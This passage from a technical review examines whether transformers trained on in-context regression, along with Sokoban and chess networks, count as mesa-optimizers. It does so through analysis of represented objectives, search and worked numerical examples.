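Evidence on the other side comes from structural priming, the tendency to reuse a grammatical structure after meeting it. In people, a structure that is unusual for its verb has a stronger priming effect, and *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports the same pattern in language models. Narnoli and Surdeanu report that Zhou and co-authors used this pattern in 2025 to argue that in-context learning is driven by errors, as gradient descent is. *Causal Interventions on Continuous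 Variables* (2026) explains that an error-driven learner changes more after a surprise, whereas if priming came only from a structure staying active for a while, its strength shouldn't depend on how surprising the structure was. But a learner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule also changes more after a surprise, so the pattern doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian updating.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain earlier outputs and their scores. They prove that attention with particular weights can combine the outputs in the same way as REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a system towards actions with high rewards. They state that the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, high-scoring examples received more attention and pulled the output towards them.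 Simply imitating the highest-scoring examples would produce similar behavior.

For some tasks, the examples may not teach the model much. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that replacing the correct labels with random ones often lowers accuracy only modestly. A learner that fitted those labels by gradient descent should do badly, so the result makes more sense if the examples help the model identify a familiar kind of task. The paper also describes work by Yin and Steinhardt on several language models. In the larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task.

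None of these studies locates an inner model in a pretrained language model, identifies the loss it should reduce, and shows by intervention that the language model's answer depends on that inner model. Researchers have established that a prompt's effect can be written as a weight change, and that prompting is not interchangeable with the kinds of fine-tuning they have tried. It remains unknown whether pretrained language models perform gradient descent on a smaller inner model on any prompt. Until someone finds such a process, researchers have no inner optimization in these models to test against the explicit-objective definition, and the case for calling in-context gradient descent mesa-optimization rests on the small networks.

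## Looking for a represented objective

The small regression networks are mesa-optimizers in the 2019 sense only if they explicitly represent an objective. Researchers know the trained weights of the single-layer and looped linear networks well enough to look for one, but people who accept the same facts about the weights have disagreed about whether these networks contain an objective.

### The 2022 forum exchange

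The disagreement began in the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a summary posted by the forum user LawrenceC. Another user, davidad, called the work "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". LawrenceC argued that this was consistent with the 2019 definition because gradient descent is an optimization algorithm, squared error is an objective, and the networks use gradient descent to reduce squared error, much as the training loop does with the networks' own weights.

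A third user, nostalgebraist, replied that the definition also requires the system to represent its objective function explicitly, and that these networks don't. A program can take a function $f$ and work out its derivative $f'$, or it can just compute a particular formula $g$ that happens to be the derivative of some function $F$. According to nostalgebraist, the transformers do only the latter. They contain no logic for differentiating an arbitrary function, and nobody could retarget them towards absolute error. Someone could probably build similar layers for absolute error, but they would just have a different formula built in.

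According to nostalgebraist, it is fair to say the networks implement "gradient descent on squared error" if the phrase names one indivisible procedure, but misleading if it suggests that they apply a general procedure, gradient descent, to squared error. The result is therefore relevant to a larger language model only if that model always uses the same objective. A layer with a built-in formula can't explain how a model works out its objective from the prompt.

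LawrenceC found it sensible to think of an optimizer as a retargetable search process, but asked what counts as retargetable. Would a transformer qualify if the prompt could switch it between gradient descent on absolute error, squared error and the largest single error? What if no prompt could switch the objective, but changing one parameter inside the network would? And how much of a circuit can someone change before it is a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target? LawrenceC suspected that there might be no clear cutoff, as with most definitions in the field.

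### Gradients written by hand

Most software for training neural networks differentiates functions. In JAX, a widely used library, the `grad` function takes a function and returns its derivative as a new function. Given a different loss, `grad` returns a different derivative.

Gradient descent doesn't need such software. *L4 Differential calculus review*, a set of teaching notes, fits a curve with one parameter $b$ to simulated data. One function, `J`, computes the squared error for a given $b$, and a separate function, `dJ`, computes the derivative from a ready-made formula without calling `J`. If someone rewrote `J` to measure absolute error, a loop that repeatedly moves $b$ against `dJ` would still reduce squared error.

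Engineers have long used formulas like this. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026), a paper on memory in neural networks, traces one of them, the least mean squares rule, to Widrow and Hoff in 1960. The rule is a single gradient step on squared error.

Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, and a loop that calls `dJ` is an ordinary learning algorithm. Like the attention layer, the loop applies a fixed update rule. If a built-in formula disqualifies the layer, it should also disqualify the loop.

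Nostalgebraist could accept this and deny that the loop is an optimizer. He could argue that the programmer did the differentiating and the loop only carries out the result, much as a toolmaker did the searching that produced the bottle cap. This would be awkward, because under the 2019 definition, mesa-optimization occurs only when a base optimizer produces the model. Suppose two engineers train the same network, one with automatic differentiation and one with a hand-derived gradient, and end up with identical weights. Even if both networks ran a full tree search over plans, only the one trained with automatic differentiation could be a mesa-optimizer.

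A better reply is that the loop is easier to retarget. A small edit to the code, replacing each residual with its sign, turns descent on squared error into descent on absolute error. No choice of weights in a linear attention layer has that effect, because the layer can only multiply and add, and those operations can't compute the sign of a number. Nostalgebraist's claim that nobody could retarget these networks towards absolute error is therefore true of the linear ones, as long as the architecture stays the same.

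LawrenceC's side can answer that the 2019 definition doesn't mention retargeting, but the definition does require an explicitly represented objective. Anyone who counts the layer as an optimizer has to explain what that requirement excludes. They could instead use a looser definition. On his website, von Oswald describes mesa-optimization as the emergence of optimization algorithms within neural networks, without mentioning a represented objective.

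### How much retargeting is enough

Retargeting is still a useful test. If one part of a system represents the objective and the rest uses it, replacing that representation should change what the system works towards. But some systems pass this test too easily.

In the constructed attention layer, the value matrix contains a single $-1$, which flips the sign of the label. Changing it to $+1$ makes the layer perform gradient ascent on the squared-error loss instead of descent. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2, labels 2 and 3, and a step size of 0.1, the implied weight then goes from 0 to −0.8 and the loss rises from 6.5 to 14.5. Changing one parameter has reversed the objective, as in LawrenceC's second question. But swapping two wires in a thermostat can also reverse its behavior, so that it heats a warm room, and few people would conclude that the wires represent an objective.

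The mesa-layer is a less trivial case. von Oswald and colleagues designed this attention layer in 2023 to solve a least-squares problem exactly in a single step. The problem includes a penalty on large weights, and a trained number $1/\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With a single weight $w$, the layer minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\, w^2 .$$

In the example, the solution is $8/(5 + 1/\lambda)$, which is 1.6 with no penalty, 1 when $1/\lambda = 3$, and 0.8 when $1/\lambda = 5$. An engineer can therefore change the objective by changing one number, but only to make the penalty stronger or weaker. The layer still never evaluates the objective, because it applies the formula for the solution. Its designers also built in that formula, so the layer is a useful comparison but not an example of an optimizer that emerged through training.

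A network that switches between three losses is closer to what nostalgebraist seems to want, but it could consist of three built-in formulas and a selector. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports work from 2023 showing that a single transformer can choose between learning algorithms to suit the task. This shows that selectors are possible, but not that the network stores a description of what it is minimizing. The survey treats the range of mesa-objectives that transformers can support as an open question.

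LawrenceC is probably right that there is no sharp cutoff, but some cases are clearer than others. Suppose a network read an arbitrary exponent $p$ from its prompt and then reduced the sum of $|y_i - w x_i|^p$. The stored value of $p$ would determine which loss the rest of the network reduced. It would be hard to deny that this network represents at least part of its objective, even if it used a fixed formula for the gradient and never computed the loss itself.

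### Whether every program optimizes something

Nostalgebraist also argued that calling the transformers optimizers is vacuous unless an optimizer must be able to adapt to a new objective. Without that requirement, any program counts as an optimizer, because one can choose a function that is highest when the program does what it already does. The same problem affects Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap example. They avoid it by defining the mesa-objective as the one "actively being used" in the optimization algorithm.

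Squared error is the same function for every prompt, apart from the data, and it correctly predicted how the trained layer would fail on inputs larger than those in training, so it wasn't invented after the fact to fit the layer. Some update rules also can't be descent on any fixed loss. For example, a rule that moves two weights around a circle eventually brings them back to where they started, which would be impossible if every step lowered the same loss. Requiring one loss to fit many prompts and many steps therefore rules out many programs without any appeal to retargeting.

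But an objective can be informative even if the system doesn't represent it. A soap film on a wire loop settles into a shape with less area than any slightly different shape. This predicts the shapes of films on loops that nobody has tried, so the objective isn't vacuous, but nothing in the film represents its area. Nostalgebraist's charge of vacuity is therefore overstated, though the objection about explicit representation doesn't depend on it.

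### The three readings applied to the example

#### A component that scores options

On the strong reading, a network needs a component that takes an option and returns its score. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use a similar standard in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where they describe optimization as considering many plans and picking the best according to an evaluation criterion.

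The constructed regression network has no represented objective. An observer can calculate that the loss falls from 6.5 to 1.7 after one layer, but no layer computes either number. Only the attention values carry labels, so labels never multiply one another. Doubling both labels therefore doubles every number in the label slots, which hold 2.4 and 2.8 after one layer instead of 1.2 and 1.4. The loss, however, would quadruple from 1.7 to 6.8. No number that the network computes quadruples, so none of them can be the loss.

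This applies to stacks of such layers and to GD++, the variant with the curvature correction, since its keys and queries also leave out the labels. It therefore covers the trained networks whose weights match these constructions, but not deep networks with softmax and MLPs, which could in principle compute a loss somewhere.

With different weights, linear attention could also compute the loss. If both the keys and the values kept the labels, the layer would multiply each residual by itself, and its sum would be twice the loss times the input of the token it is updating. The constructed matrices instead erase the label from the key, presumably because the prediction doesn't need the loss.

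#### Stored residuals

The middle reading requires only stored quantities that come from the objective and affect later computation. After one layer, the label slots hold 1.2 and 1.4, which are the residuals for a weight of 0.8. Changing the 1.4 to 0.4 before the next layer runs lowers the implied weight from 1.2 to 1.0 and the prediction for the query from 3.6 to 3.0. The next layer therefore uses the residuals, so a network with two or more layers satisfies the middle reading.

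In the first layer, by contrast, the weight starts at zero, so the residuals are the same as the labels in the prompt, 2 and 3. The layer's input therefore doesn't show whether it is correcting errors or adding up data. The labels are residuals for a weight of zero, but by that standard any system that reads labels has stored residuals before it does anything.

With a nonzero starting guess, the constructed layer compares each label with a prediction. In the regression example, a starting weight of 0.5 would give residuals of 1.5 and 2, which differ from the labels, so a single such layer would compute actual prediction errors. But the trained regression layers closely matched a construction that starts from zero.

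The middle reading therefore gives an odd result for the looped network, which uses the same weights in every layer. Those weights operate on labels in the first pass and on residuals in the second. The objective, if there is one, is visible only in how the contents of the tokens change.

#### An objective in the form of the computation

The weak reading requires only that the form of the computation determine an objective. The attention layer's formula is that of a gradient step on squared error, but a single step from zero has the same formula for several other objectives, so the layer may not meet this requirement as easily as it seems to.

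### One step fits several objectives

One layer produces an implied weight of 0.8. This is the first step of gradient descent on squared error, which would eventually reach 1.6. It is also the exact maximum of

$$8w - 5w^2 ,$$

since the slope, $8 - 10w$, is zero at 0.8. On this description, the layer has finished its task and has nothing left to improve.

This function has two natural interpretations. Apart from a constant, it is the negative of the mesa-layer's objective when $1/\lambda$ is 5, which is squared error plus a penalty of $2.5w^2$. Alternatively, $8w$ is the sum of the products of labels and predictions, which is high when they agree, and $5w^2$ is a penalty on large weights.

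A different prompt can separate the two. If the inputs are 1 and 3 with labels 2 and 3, the sum of inputs times labels is 11 and one gradient step gives 1.1. The penalized squared-error solution with the same penalty is $11/(10 + 5)$, or about 0.73, which no longer matches. The other objective becomes $11w - 5w^2$, which is highest at 1.1. This match holds for every prompt, because a gradient step from zero with step size $\eta$ always maximizes the agreement between labels and predictions, minus $w^2/(2\eta)$. Testing more prompts therefore cannot show whether a single layer takes one gradient step on squared error or fully maximizes this other objective.

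#### What more steps rule out

Further gradient steps separate most of these objectives. The table gives the weight after one, two and three steps of size 0.1 on each of five losses, using the original two examples.

| Loss to reduce | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Negative product of label and prediction | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Squared error plus $2.5w^2$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
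| $\tfrac{1}{2}(y\,w x - 1)^2$ | 0.8 | −1.6 | 5.6 |
| Absolute error | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The fourth loss comes from *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), in which the memory's target output is 1 for every key-value pair. Its first step from zero is the same as that of squared error on the labels, although the two losses look different. Only absolute error gives a different first step.

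The constructed two-layer network has an implied weight of 1.2, which makes squared error the only objective left on this list. The trained looped networks provide similar evidence, because their label slots hold residuals. Squared error also fell steadily when the researchers repeated the trained single layer with scaled-down updates. Repeated steps on the product of labels and predictions would instead have kept increasing the weight.

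More steps don't answer nostalgebraist's objection, however. They show which loss the update rule fits, but the rule could fit that loss perfectly without any part of the network representing it. In the example, every layer replaces $w$ with $0.5w + 0.8$, and the 0.5 and 0.8 follow from the data and the built-in step size. A longer run would give better evidence about this formula, but no new evidence that any part of the network uses a represented objective.

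#### Two descriptions of linear attention

The same ambiguity arises when designers of efficient language models describe how linear attention updates its memory matrix for each new token. *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) describes the update as gradient descent on an unbounded correlation objective. The objective is unbounded because larger matrix entries can always increase the agreement between stored and retrieved values, just as $8w$ has no maximum.

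Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, describe linear attention as a poor solution to squared-error regression. In their framework, a layer stores pairs of keys and values by fitting a regression to them, and retrieves a value by applying the fitted function to a query. They argue that linear attention underperforms because it ignores correlations between tokens. In the example, the exact answer divides 8 by 5, the sum of the squared inputs, while plain linear attention skips the division and uses 8.

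The layer's computation fits both descent on squared error and descent on the negative product, but how the layer uses the result can favor one description. When the regression network subtracts the result from the label slots, the next layer receives residuals, and the stack descends squared error. If the layer instead wrote the same result into a separate slot and left the labels unchanged, the next layer would add another 0.8, as in descent on the negative product. The keys, queries and values would be the same in both cases.

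The delta rule, which some newer memory layers use, makes the squared-error description more natural. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) derives the rule from squared error and explains that it writes only the difference between the target and what the memory already returns for that key. Suppose a memory stores the value 2 under the key 1 and then receives the same pair again. An additive memory will then return 4, while a delta-rule memory will still return 2 because the error is zero. *Linear Attention Architectures* describes this as a change from a pure accumulator to an error-correcting writer. On the middle reading, the delta rule has an explicit error and the additive rule doesn't, although their first write to an empty memory can be identical.

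*It's All Connected* (2025) allows an even freer choice of objective. It sorts memory layers by their inner objective, how they retain old information, and the algorithm that optimizes the objective. It notes that softmax attention is also a solution to squared error if the solution can be a weighted average of stored values instead of a fitted matrix. Wang and colleagues also count softmax attention as a regression layer.

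This is a problem for the weak reading, because if the form of the computation is enough, then practically every attention layer has an explicit squared-error objective, including those of an untrained language model. Describing layers this way helps people design them, but it can't show that training produced an optimizer.

Test-time training layers are designed to treat the memory as a small model that gradient descent trains while the network reads its input. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* cites a 2026 finding by Liu and co-authors that one common form of these layers amounts to linear attention. A programmer could therefore write the same computation with or without a loss function in the code. If explicitness depended on the code, rewriting the program would change whether the system was an optimizer, even if it performed the same operations.

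### Whether joining tokens defines the objective

The sequence predictors seem to offer a better case for a represented objective. Their early layers join neighboring items into one token. According to von Oswald and colleagues, later layers can then use the joined tokens as a training set of inputs and targets to reduce the squared error of an inner model $\Phi$.

One could conclude that the network builds its own objective by joining the tokens. Nobody tells it that item 8 is the target for item 7, and when it sees only part of each state, it learns to combine more of the past. The loss also depends on the sequence's own items, so it is a different function of $\Phi$ for every sequence.

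But the joined tokens supply only the data for this loss. They don't specify a linear inner model or squared error. The same pairs could be used with absolute error, or with a method that fits no model, such as looking up the most similar past item. If the later layers do reduce squared error, this comes from their attention weights, which stay the same for every sequence.

Nostalgebraist's objection therefore still applies. The network infers from the context which items to use as inputs and targets, but not what counts as a good fit. A spreadsheet formula for the average is comparable. For each new column of numbers, the average minimizes a different sum of squared distances, but the formula doesn't represent any of those sums.

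Some stored quantities would come closer to a represented objective. In the regression example, squared error is

$$L(w) = 6.5 - 8w + 2.5w^2 ,$$

so a network that stored the 8 and the 5 would have everything it needs to rank any two weights. With many inputs, the corresponding quantities are $X^\top y$ and $X^\top X$. Akyürek and colleagues could recover moment matrices of this kind from their transformers with probes. But the exact least-squares formula needs the same quantities, and so does Newton's method. Their presence would show that the network has summarized the data in a form from which someone could calculate the loss, not that the network uses the summary to judge options.

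### Experiments that could find one

Researchers could test how the joined tokens function by editing one so that it pairs an item with the wrong target, while leaving the original sequence unchanged. If the prediction moved to the least-squares answer for the edited pairs, that would show that later layers use the joined tokens as training data. It would not show a represented objective, because the rule for using the data would stay the same.

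To look for a represented objective, researchers have to vary the objective while keeping the data the same. They could train a network on prompts that include a marker for the kind of error it should reduce. If three examples all have the input 1 and their labels are 0, 0 and 6, the best weight is 0 for absolute error, 2 for squared error and 3 for the largest single error. These are the three objectives in LawrenceC's question.

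The researchers would then look in the middle layers for activations that encode the marker. They would copy these activations from an absolute-error run into a squared-error run, without changing the examples, the residuals or the current prediction. If the remaining layers then moved the prediction towards 0 instead of 2, the copied activations would control what the network works towards. Copying equally large but unrelated activations should not have this effect.

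A network that only selects among three built-in formulas would also pass this test, so the researchers would need to test it on losses that were absent from its training. For the sum of errors raised to the power 1.5, the best weight in the example is 1.2. Setting the activations between their values for absolute and squared error might produce 1.2, but so might a mixture of the two built-in formulas. A second prompt, with the last label changed from 6 to 12, would distinguish these explanations. The best weight for the power 1.5 is then 2.4, while a mixture of absolute and squared error that gave 1.2 on the first prompt gives 3.2. A network that kept finding the right answer for new powers would be using a description of the loss.

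Even this would not satisfy the strong reading, which requires a component that scores options. To show that such a component exists, researchers would have to find an activation that encodes a candidate's score, change the score without changing the candidate, and check whether the network's choice changes. The constructed linear networks have no such activation, and the networks trained only to reduce squared error did not need to distinguish one kind of loss from another.

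## Looking for options and a search over them

The 2019 definition also requires a search among options. For a regression network, the natural options are values of the regression weight $w$, because squared error gives each one a score.

### The missing weight vector

The constructed network never stores the weight $w$, because it uses a form of gradient descent that *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* describes as one where "data, and not weights, are updated". In the example with inputs 1 and 2, labels 2 and 3, and a query of 3, the label slots after one layer hold the residuals 1.2 and 1.4 and the negated prediction −2.4, but not the implied weight of 0.8.

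Whether the full weight vector can be recovered from the tokens depends on the queries. When each input is a single number, one query is enough, since dividing the prediction in its slot, 2.4, by the input, 3, gives the weight, 0.8. In most of the experiments, an input had ten numbers, so one prediction fixes only one combination of the ten weights. A prompt with ten queries, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, would put all ten weights in the slots.

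An observer who knows the step size can also run the layer backwards to recover the labels 2 and 3 from 1.2 and 1.4, then calculate the weight from those labels. But the prompt already contained that information before the layer ran, so if being recoverable were enough, the prompt would also count as storing the answer.

The definition also allows "possible outputs" as options, so the running prediction for the query might count as one. But nothing in the network can score that prediction, because the query has no label. Squared error can score a prediction only through the weights that produce it, and when each input has ten numbers, many different sets of weights produce the same prediction.

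The residuals are a better candidate for the options. The network stores them, every layer revises them, and each set has a definite score. Residuals of 1.2 and 1.4, for example, give the loss of 1.7, which is half the sum of their squares. One could therefore argue that the network is an optimizer because it moves through possible sets of residuals, each of which stands for a weight. This argument is reasonable, though the options would then be something the network never outputs.

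Akyürek and colleagues used probes to decode a weight vector from the later layers of deeper softmax transformers. If those networks really store the vector, the argument that relies on its absence applies only to the linear networks. But a vector that appears near the end may be only the final answer, which a direct formula would also produce, so the probes alone don't show whether the network searched for it. Better evidence of a search would be a series of decodable vectors in successive layers, with the loss falling from one to the next. Researchers would also have to shift one of these vectors and check that the prediction changed accordingly.

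### Is gradient descent a search?

In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a search, classing it as local search and hill-climbing. They say this about base optimizers, but they extend the idea to learned systems in a footnote on Universal Planning Networks, which have gradient descent built in. There they cite evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, and suggest that training might produce a similar agent entirely by itself, "including the internal optimization steps". So they apparently had no objection to counting gradient steps that a network has learned to take as search.

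Their account of when mesa-optimizers should appear also seems to fit regression. Suppose the base optimizer can supply $P$ bits of optimization, and the environment has $N$ kinds of instance that each need a different policy. If the learned algorithm does $x$ bits of work on each instance, and finding such an algorithm costs $f(x)$ bits, the total for one instance is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

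With 1,000 bits left for tuning, training supplies 100 bits per kind of instance if there are ten kinds, but only a thousandth of a bit if there are a million. In the second case, the learned algorithm has to do nearly all the work itself. Regression training is an extreme case because every prompt has new regression weights. The answer can't be built in during training, so the model must fit the examples in the forward pass.

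This establishes that the process is internal, but a process can be internal without being a search. A formula that divides one sum by another also adapts to every prompt. Measuring the work in bits doesn't distinguish a search from such a formula either. In the example, each layer replaces $w$ with $0.5w + 0.8$. If the starting weight could lie anywhere between 0 and 3.2, one layer would narrow the range to 0.8–2.4 and a second to 1.2–2.0. Each layer halves the range, which counts as one bit. A formula for the best weight would narrow the range to a point at once, so it would score higher on this measure while looking less like a search.

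One common reason for denying that the networks search is that the number of layers fixes the number of steps. This is a weak reason, because many training runs also stop after a preset number of steps, and a chess program that looks exactly four moves ahead is still searching.

The other reason is that the network generates no alternatives and compares nothing. If the two inputs are 3 and 6 instead of 1 and 2, with the same labels and step size, the first layer moves the implied weight from 0 to 2.4 and raises the loss from 6.5 to 78.5. The second layer moves the weight to −6 and raises the loss further. A procedure that compared each result with the previous one would have rejected the first step.

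But ordinary gradient descent with that step size makes the same mistake, so the objection is correct about both the network and gradient descent in general. Anyone who relies on the objection has to give up the 2019 paper's view that gradient descent is local search, or at least limit that view to versions that check their progress.

### One step, many steps and a formula

Even if gradient descent is a search, a single step of it may not be. A one-layer network starts from a weight of zero on every prompt, so its starting point is a constant, not an option it found. It then applies its formula once, without using the result of any earlier attempt. If this counted as a search, so would any calculation with a useful answer.

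A second layer works on the residuals the first layer leaves. In the example, its correction is half as large as the first layer's, and each further layer lowers the loss again. This is search by improvement if a set of residuals can count as an option. The looped linear networks are the clearest trained case, since their weights match the construction, which shows that they pass residuals from layer to layer.

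For deeper softmax networks, the options depend on which algorithm the network runs. The method that adjusts the query improves its estimate $z$ of $\tfrac{3}{5}$ by taking gradient steps on

$$2.5z^2 - 3z ,$$

a function of the inputs alone. Newton's method improves an estimate of an inverse, again without using the labels. Either method would be search by improvement, but it would not be a search for regression weights with a low squared error. A network that ran one of them could have an optimizer inside it and still not have the mesa-objective that its discoverers ascribe to it.

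A direct formula has no candidate answers. In the example, it divides 8 by 5 to get 1.6, and neither 8 nor 5 is a possible answer. Hagiwara's transformer mainly used an approximate least-squares formula, so it is unlikely to qualify as search, even though it solves the same problem.

It seems better to look for improvement among answers to the problem than within the arithmetic. Computers can divide by successive approximation, so even evaluating the formula can involve a small search. If that search counted, every program that divides this way would contain an optimizer.

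### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the paper on mesa-optimization. He thinks the word "optimizer" covers two different things, selection and control. A selection process can try any element of a search space, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Only the final output matters. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly changes a candidate solution and evaluates the result.

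A control process gets only one path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to turn sensor readings into steering and can't go back to try another route. Each decision affects what is possible later. The other paths it might have taken exist only as counterfactuals, and the controller doesn't need to represent its objective anywhere.

Demski reads the 2019 definition as covering selection and excluding control, and says that this "isn't obviously right". The definition leaves out plants, which achieve complicated things with no apparent internal target. It probably also leaves out guided missiles, even if they use a simple model of where the target is, because they are likely to calculate their course from explicit formulas instead of searching for one. A chess program is a controller, since each move in a game counts, but it uses selection internally to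 choose its moves.

A one-layer regression network resembles the missile, since it applies a formula to its data and gets one result. The same is true of a network that uses the least-squares formula.

Networks with many layers are harder to classify. They resemble selection in that only the final prediction matters in the regression experiments, so a poor intermediate prediction isn't penalized. Demski also puts stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, "solidly" on the selection side despite its imperfect feedback. But unlike a selection process, the network can't test arbitrary weights. The data and the built-in step size determine the whole path, and each layer overwrites the labels it received, so the network can't return to an earlier candidate. The residuals also act much like the error signal in a thermostat, as a quantity to push towards zero.

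Demski suggests that local search is like a search with a controller inside it, where the controller decides which option to look at next. On that view, a stack of gradient steps keeps the controller but has very little search around it. Demski also considers defining control by whether each outcome matters individually. The sequence predictors lean towards control by that test, because training scores their prediction at every position, even though their predictions do not affect the sequence.

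He does not treat the distinction as exact. At the end of the post he considers whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, and he says he is still somewhat confused. The distinction therefore can't settle the classification, but it does identify what is missing from the many-layer networks, which correct errors without choosing among options.

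### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge makes a different distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation when it arises, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned a function that maps situations to solutions. Training takes a lot of compute, but each new answer then takes only one pass through the function.

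Applied to regression, direct optimization solves

$$w^* = \arg\min_w L(w;\ \text{prompt})$$

separately for every prompt. Amortized optimization instead finds one set of network weights $\phi$ that works well on average,

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f_\phi(\text{prompt}) - y_{\text{query}}\right)^2\right],$$

and then evaluates $f_\phi$.

All the regression transformers come from the second kind of training. Mesa-optimization depends on whether $f_\phi$ contains a direct optimizer. It might, because solving each problem afresh may be the best way to give good answers. Millidge mentions in-context linear regression as an early example of this "potentially happening", since a language model might run an iterative algorithm such as gradient descent within one forward pass. He also notes that forward passes have a fixed length, no recurrence, and no support for the branching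 that a tree search needs. He expects this to make powerful mesa-optimizers hard to implement, but says he is uncertain.

The small networks have features of both direct and amortized optimizers. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer reaches the exact solution to its problem. The linear layers behave like direct optimizers in this respect, because repeating the gradient step in the example eventually brings the weight to 1.6, as long as the step size suits the data. But the step size is amortized. Training set it to a value that worked well on average, and it stays the same even when a prompt contains much larger inputs. An amortized system's performance on unfamiliar inputs depends on how well its learned function generalizes, and the regression networks fail on such inputs.

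The amortized description fits a single layer better, because the layer cannot continue towards the exact solution and its one adjustable constant reflects the average task. A stack of layers is more of a hybrid, and Millidge regards hybrids as common. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo also combine a learned guess with search when choosing a move.

A network that uses the direct formula to calculate least squares anew for each prompt computes an optimal response on the spot, as direct optimization requires. But it has no candidates, so it can be direct in this sense without being a search under the 2019 definition. Millidge does, however, expect direct optimizers to need "substantial iteration and search".

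### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have found much clearer options in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. They have three recurrent layers and run through them three times before each move.

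Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to decode, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The decoded directions form routes, often connecting boxes to particular targets. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves, the decoded plans improved during the extra computation.

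To test whether the plans matter, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route.

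| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network stores plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. Bush and colleagues show cases where a decoded route runs into a problem and a longer route replaces it, or where a box's route switches to another target. They present these examples as suggestive and qualitative.

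In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism in a network of the same design. They could read the plans without probes, because certain channels of the hidden state, called path channels, become active on the squares where a box or the player will move in a given direction. Removing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for 37 other channels. Editing the channels for box movement made the network take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3 percent of cases.

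The plans grow through learned connections. Some extend a route forwards from a box, and others extend it backwards from a target. An obstacle produces negative activation, which spreads back along the route and removes it, so another route can replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also built a level with two equally good routes for one box, right then down or down then right. Both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one then suppressed the other through connections between the channels for different directions. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The regression studies include no comparable intervention on the choice itself.

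It is less certain whether the network chooses by a score. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a route's activation to a value function, a learned estimate of how good an action is. But the strength does not reflect the route's length, although training penalized every move. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer one. In the level with two equal routes, a built-in bias broke the tie. So the study shows competing routes and a way to discard blocked ones, but no separate component that takes a finished plan and returns its value.

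Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is an agentic mesa-optimizer. They contrast it with the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues, whose in-context regression they do not consider agentic. The 2019 definition doesn't require agency, so this contrast doesn't exclude the regression networks from being mesa-optimizers. The evidence of competing plans is more relevant, because such plans meet the search requirement in a way that gradient steps do not.

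### Future moves in a chess network

Like the other strongest chess programs, Leela Chess Zero searches through a tree of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed this search and studied the transformer that proposes the moves. It has 15 layers, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and chooses a move in a single forward pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to be enough to solve these puzzles.

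In each puzzle, the best line of play begins with the network's move, the opponent's reply and the network's next move. A simple probe could decode the square where that next move lands with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues then ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activation on that future square into the run on the original board. In layer 10, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. They also found an attention head that often moves information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

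The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It does this in a fixed number of layers, which is another reason not to treat fixed depth as decisive. But Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play, and they state that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

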